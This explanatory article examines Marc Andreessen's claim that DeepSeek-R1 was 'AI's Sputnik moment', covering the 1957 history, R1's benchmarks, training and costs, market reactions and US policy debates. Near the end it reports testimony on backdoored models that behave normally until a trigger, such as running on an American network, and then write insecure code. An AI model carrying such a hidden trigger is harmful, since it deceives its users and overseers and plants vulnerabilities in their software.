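# Marc Andreessen's claim that DeepSeek-R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment"

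## What did Andreessen post, and what did the comparison mean?

On 26 January 2025, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on X: "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." DeepSeek-R1 is an AI model that a Chinese company had released six days earlier. Sputnik 1 was a Soviet satellite that went into orbit on 4 October 1957, before any American one. A "Sputnik moment" is an event that convinces a country that a rival has overtaken it or soon will. Many readers took the post to mean that China had caught up with the United States in AI, though Andreessen had not written that.

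Andreessen became known in the 1990s for co-writing Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founding Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which buys stakes in young technology companies. He also sits on the board of Meta, Facebook's owner, according to the speaker biography in Webex's *Venture & AI*.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, is an offshoot of a hedge fund called High-Flyer (Fortune, 2025). R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and published the weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, so that anyone could download and run it. People in the industry, including Andreessen, usually call such a model "open source", but "open weights" is more exact because DeepSeek did not release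 its training data. R1 performed about as well as o1, a model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released a few months before. That put R1 near the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. Few Americans had expected this of a Chinese company, partly because US export controls had limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip with reduced specifications that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under the first version of those rules.

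### The week of the post

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The next day Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion private venture to build data centres. The New Zealand journalist Bennett recalled that Trump said it would keep the United States ahead of China. Trump was already using the language of the "AI race", in which AI development is a contest that one of the two countries will win.

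Andreessen first gave his opinion of R1 in a post on Friday 24 January. NE Herald's *DeepSeek Chinese AI chatbot pushes American stock market into chaos* reproduces the post, in which he called R1 "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen" and, because DeepSeek had released it as open source, "a profound gift to the world". He added robot and saluting-face emojis. On the same day, however, Neal Khosla, a health-technology entrepreneur, wrote that DeepSeek was a Chinese state "psyop" and that the company was faking its low costs to damage American AI.

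Over the weekend DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of the US iPhone chart, and the mood on social media turned to something like "sky is falling", in the words of Kowatek's *DeepSeek panic triggers tech stock sell-off as Chinese AI tops App Store*, a repost of an Ars Technica article. Andreessen posted the Sputnik comparison at 2.16pm California time on Sunday 26 January, according to Booth and Milmo's *Into the deep* (2025) in the Guardian Weekly. US technology shares plunged on Monday, less than a day later, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek* (2025) attributed the fall to DeepSeek. The timing is weak evidence that the post helped cause the sell-off, because R1 had been out for a week and the app's rise also gave investors plenty to worry about.

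Some websites date the post to 27 January. One of them, Global Advisors' *DeepSeek-R1 is AI's Sputnik moment*, also spells the model's name with a hyphen that Andreessen did not use. Both errors probably come from an article that Fortune published at 9 a.m. New York time that Monday, Hetzner's (2025) *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is 'AI's Sputnik moment'*. It quoted the post with the hyphen, but further down it embedded the original, which has no hyphen and shows the correct date. Aussienomics' *AI's Sputnik moment* also dates the post to Monday, but correctly, because it was already Monday morning in Australia.

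Hetzner's article matters because it is an early example of the post appearing alongside the claim about China. The headline uses the word "warn" for Andreessen's post, and Hetzner wrote, in his own voice, that R1 suggested that China "has caught up to the United States" and might be about to pull ahead. A day later, GBH's *What is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company upending the stock market* (2025) described the same idea more carefully, as a worry among some observers of the US industry, and added "if true". Neither article attributes the claim to Andreessen, but a reader who saw it next to his six-word post could easily have done so.

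### What happened in 1957

Sputnik was a 184-pound metal ball that sent out radio beeps, but the rocket that launched it frightened Americans. The Soviet Union had adapted an intercontinental missile for the launch, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could in principle carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. In November a second, much heavier Sputnik took a dog into space. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on television when the rocket collapsed in flames on its pad.

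President Dwight Eisenhower was calmer than most of the country, and he had some reason to be. Five days after the launch, he told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". Secret U-2 spy flights gave him a view of Soviet bases that the public lacked, and an Army rocket team under Wernher von Braun could probably have orbited a satellite in 1956 if Washington had let it try. The United States put its first satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January 1958.

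Congress and the press wanted more than reassurance from Eisenhower, and he acted within a year. He appointed James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, to fund long-range military research. Eisenhower then signed the National Defense Education Act, which offered loans to students and paid for the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened that October. The federal government had never before funded and organised American science on this scale in peacetime.

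The alarm over Sputnik also led politicians and journalists to believe, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, American intelligence analysts had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Although the Soviets had reached orbit first, the United States was ahead in missiles. The reforms that the mistaken fear helped bring about lasted anyway.

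### Earlier Sputnik moments

American politicians have used the phrase ever since, usually when asking for funding. In his State of the Union address of January 2011, President Barack Obama said "This is our generation's Sputnik moment" and asked for more public investment in biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. He mentioned that China now had the world's fastest computer. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking US military officer, said that a Chinese test of a hypersonic weapon was "very close" to a Sputnik moment.

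The phrase had already been used in AI with the roles reversed. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, titled the first chapter of his book *AI Superpowers* (2018) "China's Sputnik Moment". He was referring to the shock of AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months after the second match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, a survey of reactions on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a comment by Kai-Fu Lee about DeepSeek. He recalled predicting that the United States would lead in breakthroughs and China in engineering, and wrote that he felt "vindicated".

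None of these uses required that a rival had caught up overall. Obama was not conceding that China led in science, and Lee saw the effort that followed AlphaGo as the important part.

### Readings of the post

Andreessen added no explanation, so readers have to decide which features of the 1957 launch he had in mind. He may have meant only the surprise that a very good piece of engineering had come from a place where few were looking. His praise two days earlier supports this reading, and so does his choice of "AI's" rather than "America's", as if the event belonged to the whole field. He also described the release as a surprise in The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026), a podcast that the firm posted on 7 January 2026 and that he seems to have recorded late in 2025. He called the release the year's "supernova moment" and said he was surprised by how good the model was, that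 its makers released it as open source, that they did so from China, and that they worked for a hedge fund rather than a university or a big technology company.

The most widespread interpretation was that America had lost its lead, or was about to. This interpretation rests mostly on the metaphor itself, because in 1957 the Soviets had done something the Americans had not yet managed. That weekend's talk of China catching up probably encouraged it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected at once. He wrote on LinkedIn that people who concluded that China was surpassing the United States were reading the event wrongly: "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones." His view is much closer to what Andreessen had posted that Friday.

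Andreessen may also have meant the post as a call to mobilise. Americans tend to remember Sputnik as the scare that led to the Moon landings, and Kowatek's *How DeepSeek changed Silicon Valley's AI landscape*, another repost, similarly explains the reference as a launch that pushed the United States into serious effort. This reading would fit what Andreessen had been saying for some time. In July 2024, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) had called "American technology supremacy" a first-class political issue and bad government policy the main threat to start-ups.

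Andreessen's own words best support reading the comparison as an expression of surprise, which is compatible with reading it as a call to action. The reading that the United States had lost its lead has the least support, because he wrote nothing that week asserting it and his later remarks mostly describe American laboratories going first and Chinese ones following closely.

### What a16z made of the phrase

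Andreessen's firm, a16z, took up the comparison within days. On 31 January, *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, by a16z partner Alex Rampell (2025), opened with the 1957 launch and then called the analogy "a bit imprecise". Rampell thought the comparison probably undersold R1. He argued that anyone can copy software at once, while rockets are scarce and slow to rebuild. He also argued that the space race was largely about weapons, but AI could become the "brain layer for everything", so whoever controls it also shapes the answers people get about, say, the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. He dismissed the theory of a Communist plot because China has so much mathematical talent that a breakthrough there should surprise nobody.

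Rampell directed his criticism mainly at the Biden administration. He said its AI policy was hostile to open source and had "ended up just limiting America's lead", and he accused Biden of trying to cap computing power and bar open models by executive order. That overstates the order, which required developers to report very large training runs and told officials to study open weights, but prohibited neither. Rampell hoped DeepSeek would "light a fire" under both government and companies, and he wanted light regulation and "open innovation" from the government. Sputnik is an odd precedent for the state stepping back, because Eisenhower and Congress answered the satellite with new agencies and public spending, a response Rampell himself described as an expensive federal crash programme.

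A week later the firm released a podcast with its partner Martin Casado and its board partner Steven Sinofsky. Its title, *DeepSeek: America's Sputnik Moment for AI?* (Sinofsky and Casado, 2025), made the moment America's rather than AI's and phrased the comparison as a question. In the show notes, the firm promises lessons from the history of the internet and asks how founders, researchers and policymakers should act if the comparison holds.

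Andreessen's later account was more qualified than his six-word post. In the January 2026 podcast, he said there was a very good case that the United States and China were in a new cold war. He also gave the counterargument that the Soviet Union sold the world little besides wheat, oil and weapons, while American manufacturers depend on Chinese parts and Chinese factories depend on American customers. He said DeepSeek had "fired the starting gun" in software, and judged that China was still working to catch up in chips but was starting out ahead in robotics. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), a February conversation with Jeetu Patel of Cisco, he said the world would end up running on either American or Chinese AI unless open source displaced both. He said that whatever the big American laboratories do, "China figures out a way to do it in open source form". He also thought DeepSeek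 had surprised China as much as America.

### Did Andreessen have an interest in the alarm?

Some critics thought the post self-serving. TechTwisted's *AI's False Sputnik Moment*, an article on a minor technology site, points out that a16z manages $52 billion and holds stakes in AI and defence companies, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril, that stand to gain when Americans fear Chinese AI. The firm had already warned repeatedly that America might lose its edge to China. It also had ties to the new government. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, had become Trump's senior policy adviser on AI, and by June 2026 Andreessen himself sat on the President's council of science advisers, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026).

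In January 2026, Andreessen recalled a push in Washington two years earlier to restrict or even ban much of AI. He said the policy landscape had since "improved dramatically" because people now saw a "two horse race". By his account, the sense of a Chinese rival helped bring about the policies that his firm had lobbied for.

But Andreessen also called R1 a gift to the world and kept saying that it caught the Chinese government by surprise, so he probably wasn't only trying to frighten people. A cheap and freely available rival was also bad news for some of a16z's own holdings, especially OpenAI. The praise for openness was not entirely disinterested, though. The firm had invested heavily in companies that publish open models, such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, and had fought SB 1047, a California bill that Andreessen said would make open-source developers liable for later misuse. This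 interest doesn't make the post insincere, and he had held much the same views before R1 appeared, but it does mean that a16z could use the model as either good or bad news. Rampell called it a gift in January 2025. In April 2026, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), the firm's summary of a talk, described Chinese developers as capturing "the open-source heartbeat of global AI" through DeepSeek and still blamed Biden.

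## Was R1 comparable to Sputnik, and had China caught up?

Whether Andreessen's comparison was a good one depends on how R1 measured up to the best American models and whether DeepSeek had done anything that nobody else had, not on his investments. DeepSeek published enough about its work to allow fairly firm answers, although the often-repeated cost of $6 million needs a lot of explanation.

### What R1 could do

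The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model. All are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | High school competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
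| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 and OpenAI's o1 were about level in mathematics and contest programming, but o1 was ahead in science and code editing, and far ahead in factual recall. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, so differences of a point or two mean little. Outside evidence came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. On 24 January 2025, two days before the Sputnik post, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

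R1 was also far cheaper to use than OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) generated, while OpenAI charged $60, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga.

OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024 and announced a stronger successor, o3, in December. R1 roughly matched the reasoning model OpenAI was selling, but OpenAI had already built a better one.

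### How DeepSeek trained it

R1's reasoning came mostly from reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. DeepSeek first tried the method on an experimental version, R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic, and a simple program checked them. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

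DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other 15. It took the answer's reward, subtracted the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, for example, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, leaving the format reward aside. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those with positive scores. The usual method needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group makes the second model unnecessary.

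DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples of human reasoning at this stage, yet its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But the answers were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and ran the reinforcement learning again. It then trained the model on about 800,000 more examples, roughly a quarter of them on tasks such as writing and factual questions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

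Researchers took this method seriously. Huan Sun of Ohio State University said that almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have been influenced by R1, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of a Nature news report from September 2025.

### What the $6 million paid for

The famous $5.576 million figure is for training V3, the model underneath R1. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3's final training run took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, and assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek didn't actually pay this rent, because it used its own cluster of 2,048 chips.

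Assuming the same GPU rental price, DeepSeek later estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost only another $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1. That brings the estimated total for both stages to about $5.9 million.

DeepSeek stated that its training cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American rival of DeepSeek, cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H800's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. He objected to the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because it compares the cost of one training run with entire company budgets.

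A fairer comparison is with other single training runs. Taboga cites Stanford University estimates of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closer match for V3, had cost "a few $10M's". Depending on the model chosen, V3 was therefore about 5 to 30 times cheaper, a large saving but far smaller than in the popular story.

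The narrow figure is at least plausible, although some people doubted even that number. A calculation from standard formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives about 2.5 million chip hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The calculation cannot confirm how much text DeepSeek used, and outsiders have no way to check.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU-hours on better chips, about 11 times as many hours as V3, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). V3's design accounts for much of the difference. Through a technique called "mixture of experts", it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion.

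### Eight months behind, and on trend?

Tim Fist, who directs technology policy at the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, called the Sputnik analogy "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading" in testimony prepared for a House subcommittee in April 2025 (*Written Testimony of Tim Fist*). He argued that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the state of the art, because V3 performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. V3 had cost about a tenth as much. But the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year across the industry, so Fist concluded that V3 "wasn't too far off" the trend.

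His numbers do not support that conclusion. A fourfold fall in a year means a fall of about 2.5 times in eight months (4 to the power of 8/12). At that rate, a tenfold fall would take about 20 months. If Fist's figures are right, V3 was four times cheaper than the trend predicted, or about a year ahead of it.

The tenfold figure may be too high. Fist used an outside estimate of the computing behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal to about 20,000 H800s running for three months. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost almost $90 million, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's "a few $10M's". If the true cost was $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, still twice the saving the trend predicts.

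Amodei also thought V3 was on trend, and his argument is more coherent because it also adjusts for quality. He expected costs to have fallen three- to fourfold since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He then judged V3 worse than the American models by a factor of about two in computing, so a model of its quality should have been cheaper still. Multiplying the two, he reckoned a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. That is a little high, because he put V3 seven to ten months behind, and over that time a fourfold annual fall lowers costs by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2, or roughly 4.5 to 6.3 after the adjustment for quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would still be about on trend. But the factor of two is Amodei's own judgement of a competitor, and he had been campaigning for tighter export controls.

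Both calculations concern V3, and "eight months behind" fits R1 less well. R1 came out just over four months after o1-preview, and no American company was selling a comparable reasoning model in mid-2024. Amodei argued that reinforcement learning of this kind was new and still cheap, so several companies with strong base models could briefly reach the same level. He found R1 much less interesting than V3. One commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, which the team behind the ARC-AGI reasoning test considered more important than R1.

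### Testing the analogy

The comparison is weakest on who came first, because OpenAI had a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. DeepSeek did have a claim to being first in efficiency. Amodei accepted that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the expected fall in costs. He said a Chinese company being first had "never happened before" and was "geopolitically significant".

The comparison is also weak because Sputnik beat the first American satellite by just under four months, whereas DeepSeek was some months behind its American rivals. Huw Roberts, an associate fellow of the British defence think tank RUSI, defined a true Sputnik moment in *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* as one in which American capabilities are surpassed. R1 did not meet that standard. Roberts thought a real one might come from Chinese companies putting cheap AI to better use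 across the economy, in which case Americans would notice only slowly. It might also come from a different approach to AI, such as systems modelled on the brain, if building ever larger models stopped bringing worthwhile gains.

The two cases differ even more clearly in openness. The Soviet Union kept its rocket designs secret, while DeepSeek gave away R1's weights and described its method. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, thought R1 was closer to Google's 2004 disclosures, which showed that it ran its search engine on large numbers of cheap, ordinary computers. On this view, DeepSeek had shown everyone a less expensive method that competitors could adopt. Roberts similarly expected Western companies to build on DeepSeek's techniques with more computing power than DeepSeek had.

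Sputnik was also a state project, whereas DeepSeek is a private company that grew out of a hedge fund. Yasir Atalan, in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, noted that three other Chinese laboratories announced strong models at around the same time. He thought the government had probably coordinated the releases, but gave no evidence. The columnist Fareed Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought private ownership made DeepSeek's success more alarming. He argued that few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's, but DeepSeek was a private company that had done brilliant work cheaply in the most important technology of the future. He thought this made the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik".

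Atalan and Fist both stressed that DeepSeek relied on American technology. It trained its models on Nvidia chips, and V3 uses the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The chips are stronger evidence of this reliance than the Transformer, which every leading laboratory uses. DeepSeek also added important techniques of its own. The Soviet rocket programme had likewise begun with foreign technology, using captured German designs.

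OpenAI researchers also suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of their models. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its Nature paper that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, though it acknowledged that V3's training data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the reviewers, could not rule out copying, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without it.

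The best case for the analogy is that R1 overturned an assumption about American leadership, which has little to do with these technical points. The Diplomat's *China's DeepSeek Is America's AI Sputnik Moment* (2025) begins with a common saying that the United States invents and China commercialises, and Zakaria thought American confidence in a safe lead now looked like "hubris". R1 seems to have damaged that confidence, as Sputnik did in 1957. But surprise depends partly on what people expected. In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025), the British writer Kenan Malik argued that the same model from an American university would have won praise without the global tumult. He thought R1's real effect was on the economics of AI and saw no technical advance in it, which undersells the training method.

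### What investors feared

Taboga's study suggests that investors in the sell-off of 27 January were mostly worried about something other than the contest between the United States and China. He compared share prices around R1's rise to fame with those around 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
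| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times. In 2025, however, chipmakers and other suppliers of computing power lost the most, while Meta, which develops its own AI models, gained. Investors seem to have been more worried that AI would need fewer chips than that China would defeat American developers. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, and other Chinese laboratories fell the most after its release.

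Taboga did not try to isolate the effect of either model, and he called the choice of dates somewhat arbitrary. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip shares generally and reacting to a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

Demand for chips kept growing after R1. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, the tendency for people to use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because Nvidia might have grown as quickly without DeepSeek.

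Usage also shifted toward Chinese and other open models in the same period. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the share of its traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, though those models' traffic rose almost fortyfold. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so the shift was probably slower elsewhere.

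### The gap since R1

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by seven months on average since 2023. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found in September 2025 that the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every test.

Kimi K3 came closer than that. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge. That put K3 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long office projects, it came second to Fable 5. Howard Liu (2026), in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?*, reported fears in Silicon Valley that the gap had shrunk to weeks. The ranking changed within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top of the index. Moonshot temporarily stopped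 taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

It is also uncertain how much of K3's ability was Moonshot's own work. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, coding and using software tools, the areas where K3 later did best. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3. Taboga doubts that copying alone could produce a model that handles long tasks well, because a copy does not learn to recover from its own mistakes.

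By November 2026 the top three models on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, were all American. China had therefore not caught up at the frontier, although its best models were probably months behind rather than years. Rankings of public models may understate the American lead. Taboga found no public evidence that American laboratories keep stronger models in reserve, but Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than those they have released.

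## How was the phrase used in US policy arguments?

On 27 January 2025, the day after Andreessen's post, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a short speech in the Congressional Record, that people were calling "today's announcement from China" AI's Sputnik moment for America. The added words "for America" presented an event in AI as a national setback.

The next day Schumer went further in *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*: "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere." He meant the economy, the armed forces, science and education. He thought it would be far worse if China were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He asked both parties for legislation and investment but named no bill or sum. His argument assumes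 that a country behind in AI could not compensate in other fields, and that it would stay behind. The second assumption is odd because the speech was about DeepSeek, which had just closed most of a gap in a few months.

Schumer also got the timing wrong. R1 had been out for a week, and DeepSeek's app had taken days to top the iPhone chart, not the "hours" he claimed. These mistakes made R1 look more like Sputnik, which did appear overnight. Anyone in Washington who followed AI had already had a week to read DeepSeek's R1 paper and a month to read its V3 paper.

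President Trump used a different phrase that Monday, calling DeepSeek's rise a "wake-up call" for American industries, Fortune (2025) reported. He also thought it was good that people were finding cheaper ways to build AI, according to *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025).

Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that some senators doubted DeepSeek's claims. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was as powerful as its makers said. John Cornyn, a Republican, relayed a suggestion that "China may be lying", but thought that if the technology was real, its open release was "good news" because American companies could build on it. Mike Rounds, also a Republican, thought the United States was already "on the right track".

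### Opposed remedies

Politicians and experts used DeepSeek to argue for at least six policies, some of which contradict each other. Many of these policies came up on 8 April 2025, when a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". Hendrix and Lennett (2025) published the testimony in *Transcript*.

Gregory Allen, who runs the AI centre at the think tank CSIS, wanted tighter export controls. He told the hearing that DeepSeek's chief executive had named the controls as the company's biggest problem, ahead of money and talent. Allen thought that without the controls, the world's largest AI computing cluster might well have been in China. He blamed slow enforcement for much of what Chinese companies had bought. The Biden administration signalled in July 2024 that it would restrict high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for about half the value of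 an Nvidia AI chip, but did not act until December. The Chinese technology company Huawei used those months to stockpile several years' supply. Allen therefore asked for more staff, money and technology for the agency that enforces the rules.

Critics of the controls, by contrast, argued that the chip shortage could spur Chinese innovation. Froman's *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025) collects the views of experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Kat Duffy, argued that the more the United States constrains Chinese developers, the more it risks making China the leader in cheap, energy-saving AI, which many governments prefer to ever-larger models. Her colleague Sebastian Elbaum thought the lack of top chips had probably led DeepSeek's engineers to some of their best ideas. The main objection, also in the collection, is that DeepSeek almost certainly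 benefited from enforcement gaps that the government could close.

Scarcity probably did make DeepSeek more efficient, but the company would presumably have done even better with more chips, since it complains so much about the controls. R1 is also a poor test of the later, stricter rules, because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023.

The Trump administration both tightened and loosened controls on chip exports. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China after it could no longer sell the H800 there, and in July it agreed to grant them. Between those decisions, it scrapped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited who outside the United States could buy advanced chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disliked the rule, PC Gamer reported, as did David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's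 chief adviser on AI.

Sacks had already cited R1 to argue for lighter regulation. In a post that Quartz quoted, he wrote that the model showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", the 2023 executive order on AI safety. He said the order had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, likewise blamed Biden's policies for DeepSeek's progress. Fortune replied that China had recently adopted AI rules of its own. The timing also weakens Sacks's argument, since OpenAI developed and released o1 while Biden's order was in force.

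At the hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, counted 958 pending AI bills, most of them in state legislatures, and said that small companies could not cope with so many different sets of rules. He wanted Congress to override the states or impose a moratorium, as it had done with some internet taxes in 1998. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairing the hearing, agreed in principle but warned that "we can't preempt something with nothing", meaning that Congress would first have to write federal rules.

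Of the proposed remedies, public funding for research most resembled America's 1958 response to Sputnik. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told the hearing "we are in a Sputnik moment" and asked for more funding for basic AI research, public datasets and computing power for universities. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, gave the example of Andrew Barto, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The National Science Foundation had funded his early work on reinforcement learning, the method behind R1's reasoning. Lofgren accused the Trump administration of sabotaging American leadership by firing technical staff and cancelling grants.

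Thierer dismissed "industrial policy gimmicks", and the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned against subsidies that corrupt markets. Their objections had some merit, since DeepSeek was privately funded. But neither criticized basic research, and Obernolte was sponsoring a bill to give researchers publicly funded computing power.

Babin and Obernolte also wanted more American open-weight models. Babin feared that if developers around the world built on DeepSeek, their products could promote the Chinese Communist Party's values and contain hidden vulnerabilities. In his written testimony, Fist added that large organisations are slow to approve new software and so tend to keep the first model they choose. DeepSeek's models already had 12 million downloads, half as many as Meta's. He proposed prizes for American developers who published their models. But China can download American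 models too. Warner wanted to keep China from getting the best ones, and Fist's notes cite a Reuters report that Chinese researchers had built a military model on Meta's Llama.

Banning DeepSeek was the quickest measure to take. By April, NASA and the US Navy had barred it from their devices. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, had introduced a bill to do the same across the federal government. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, went much further with a bill to prohibit trade in AI technology with China.

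Supporters of the narrower bans mostly worried about data. Stoyanovich noted that, under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' prompts and device information on servers in China. This is a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but it doesn't apply to the weights, which people can run without sending anything to DeepSeek. Fist worried that the weights could contain a backdoor. Researchers at Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets some trigger, such as a sign that it is running on an American organisation's network, and then to write insecure code. Fist said nobody could yet reliably detect such a backdoor, but he gave no evidence that DeepSeek's models contained one.

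### Lessons from a misleading analogy

Fist had called the analogy "technically misleading" in writing, but in person he called it only "somewhat incomplete". He based his advice on the differences between DeepSeek and Sputnik. He argued that the United States had time to prepare for a real breakthrough because DeepSeek was still behind, and that Americans needed ways to check its models for hidden dangers because anyone could download them. He also argued that DeepSeek's dependence on American chips gave the US government leverage.

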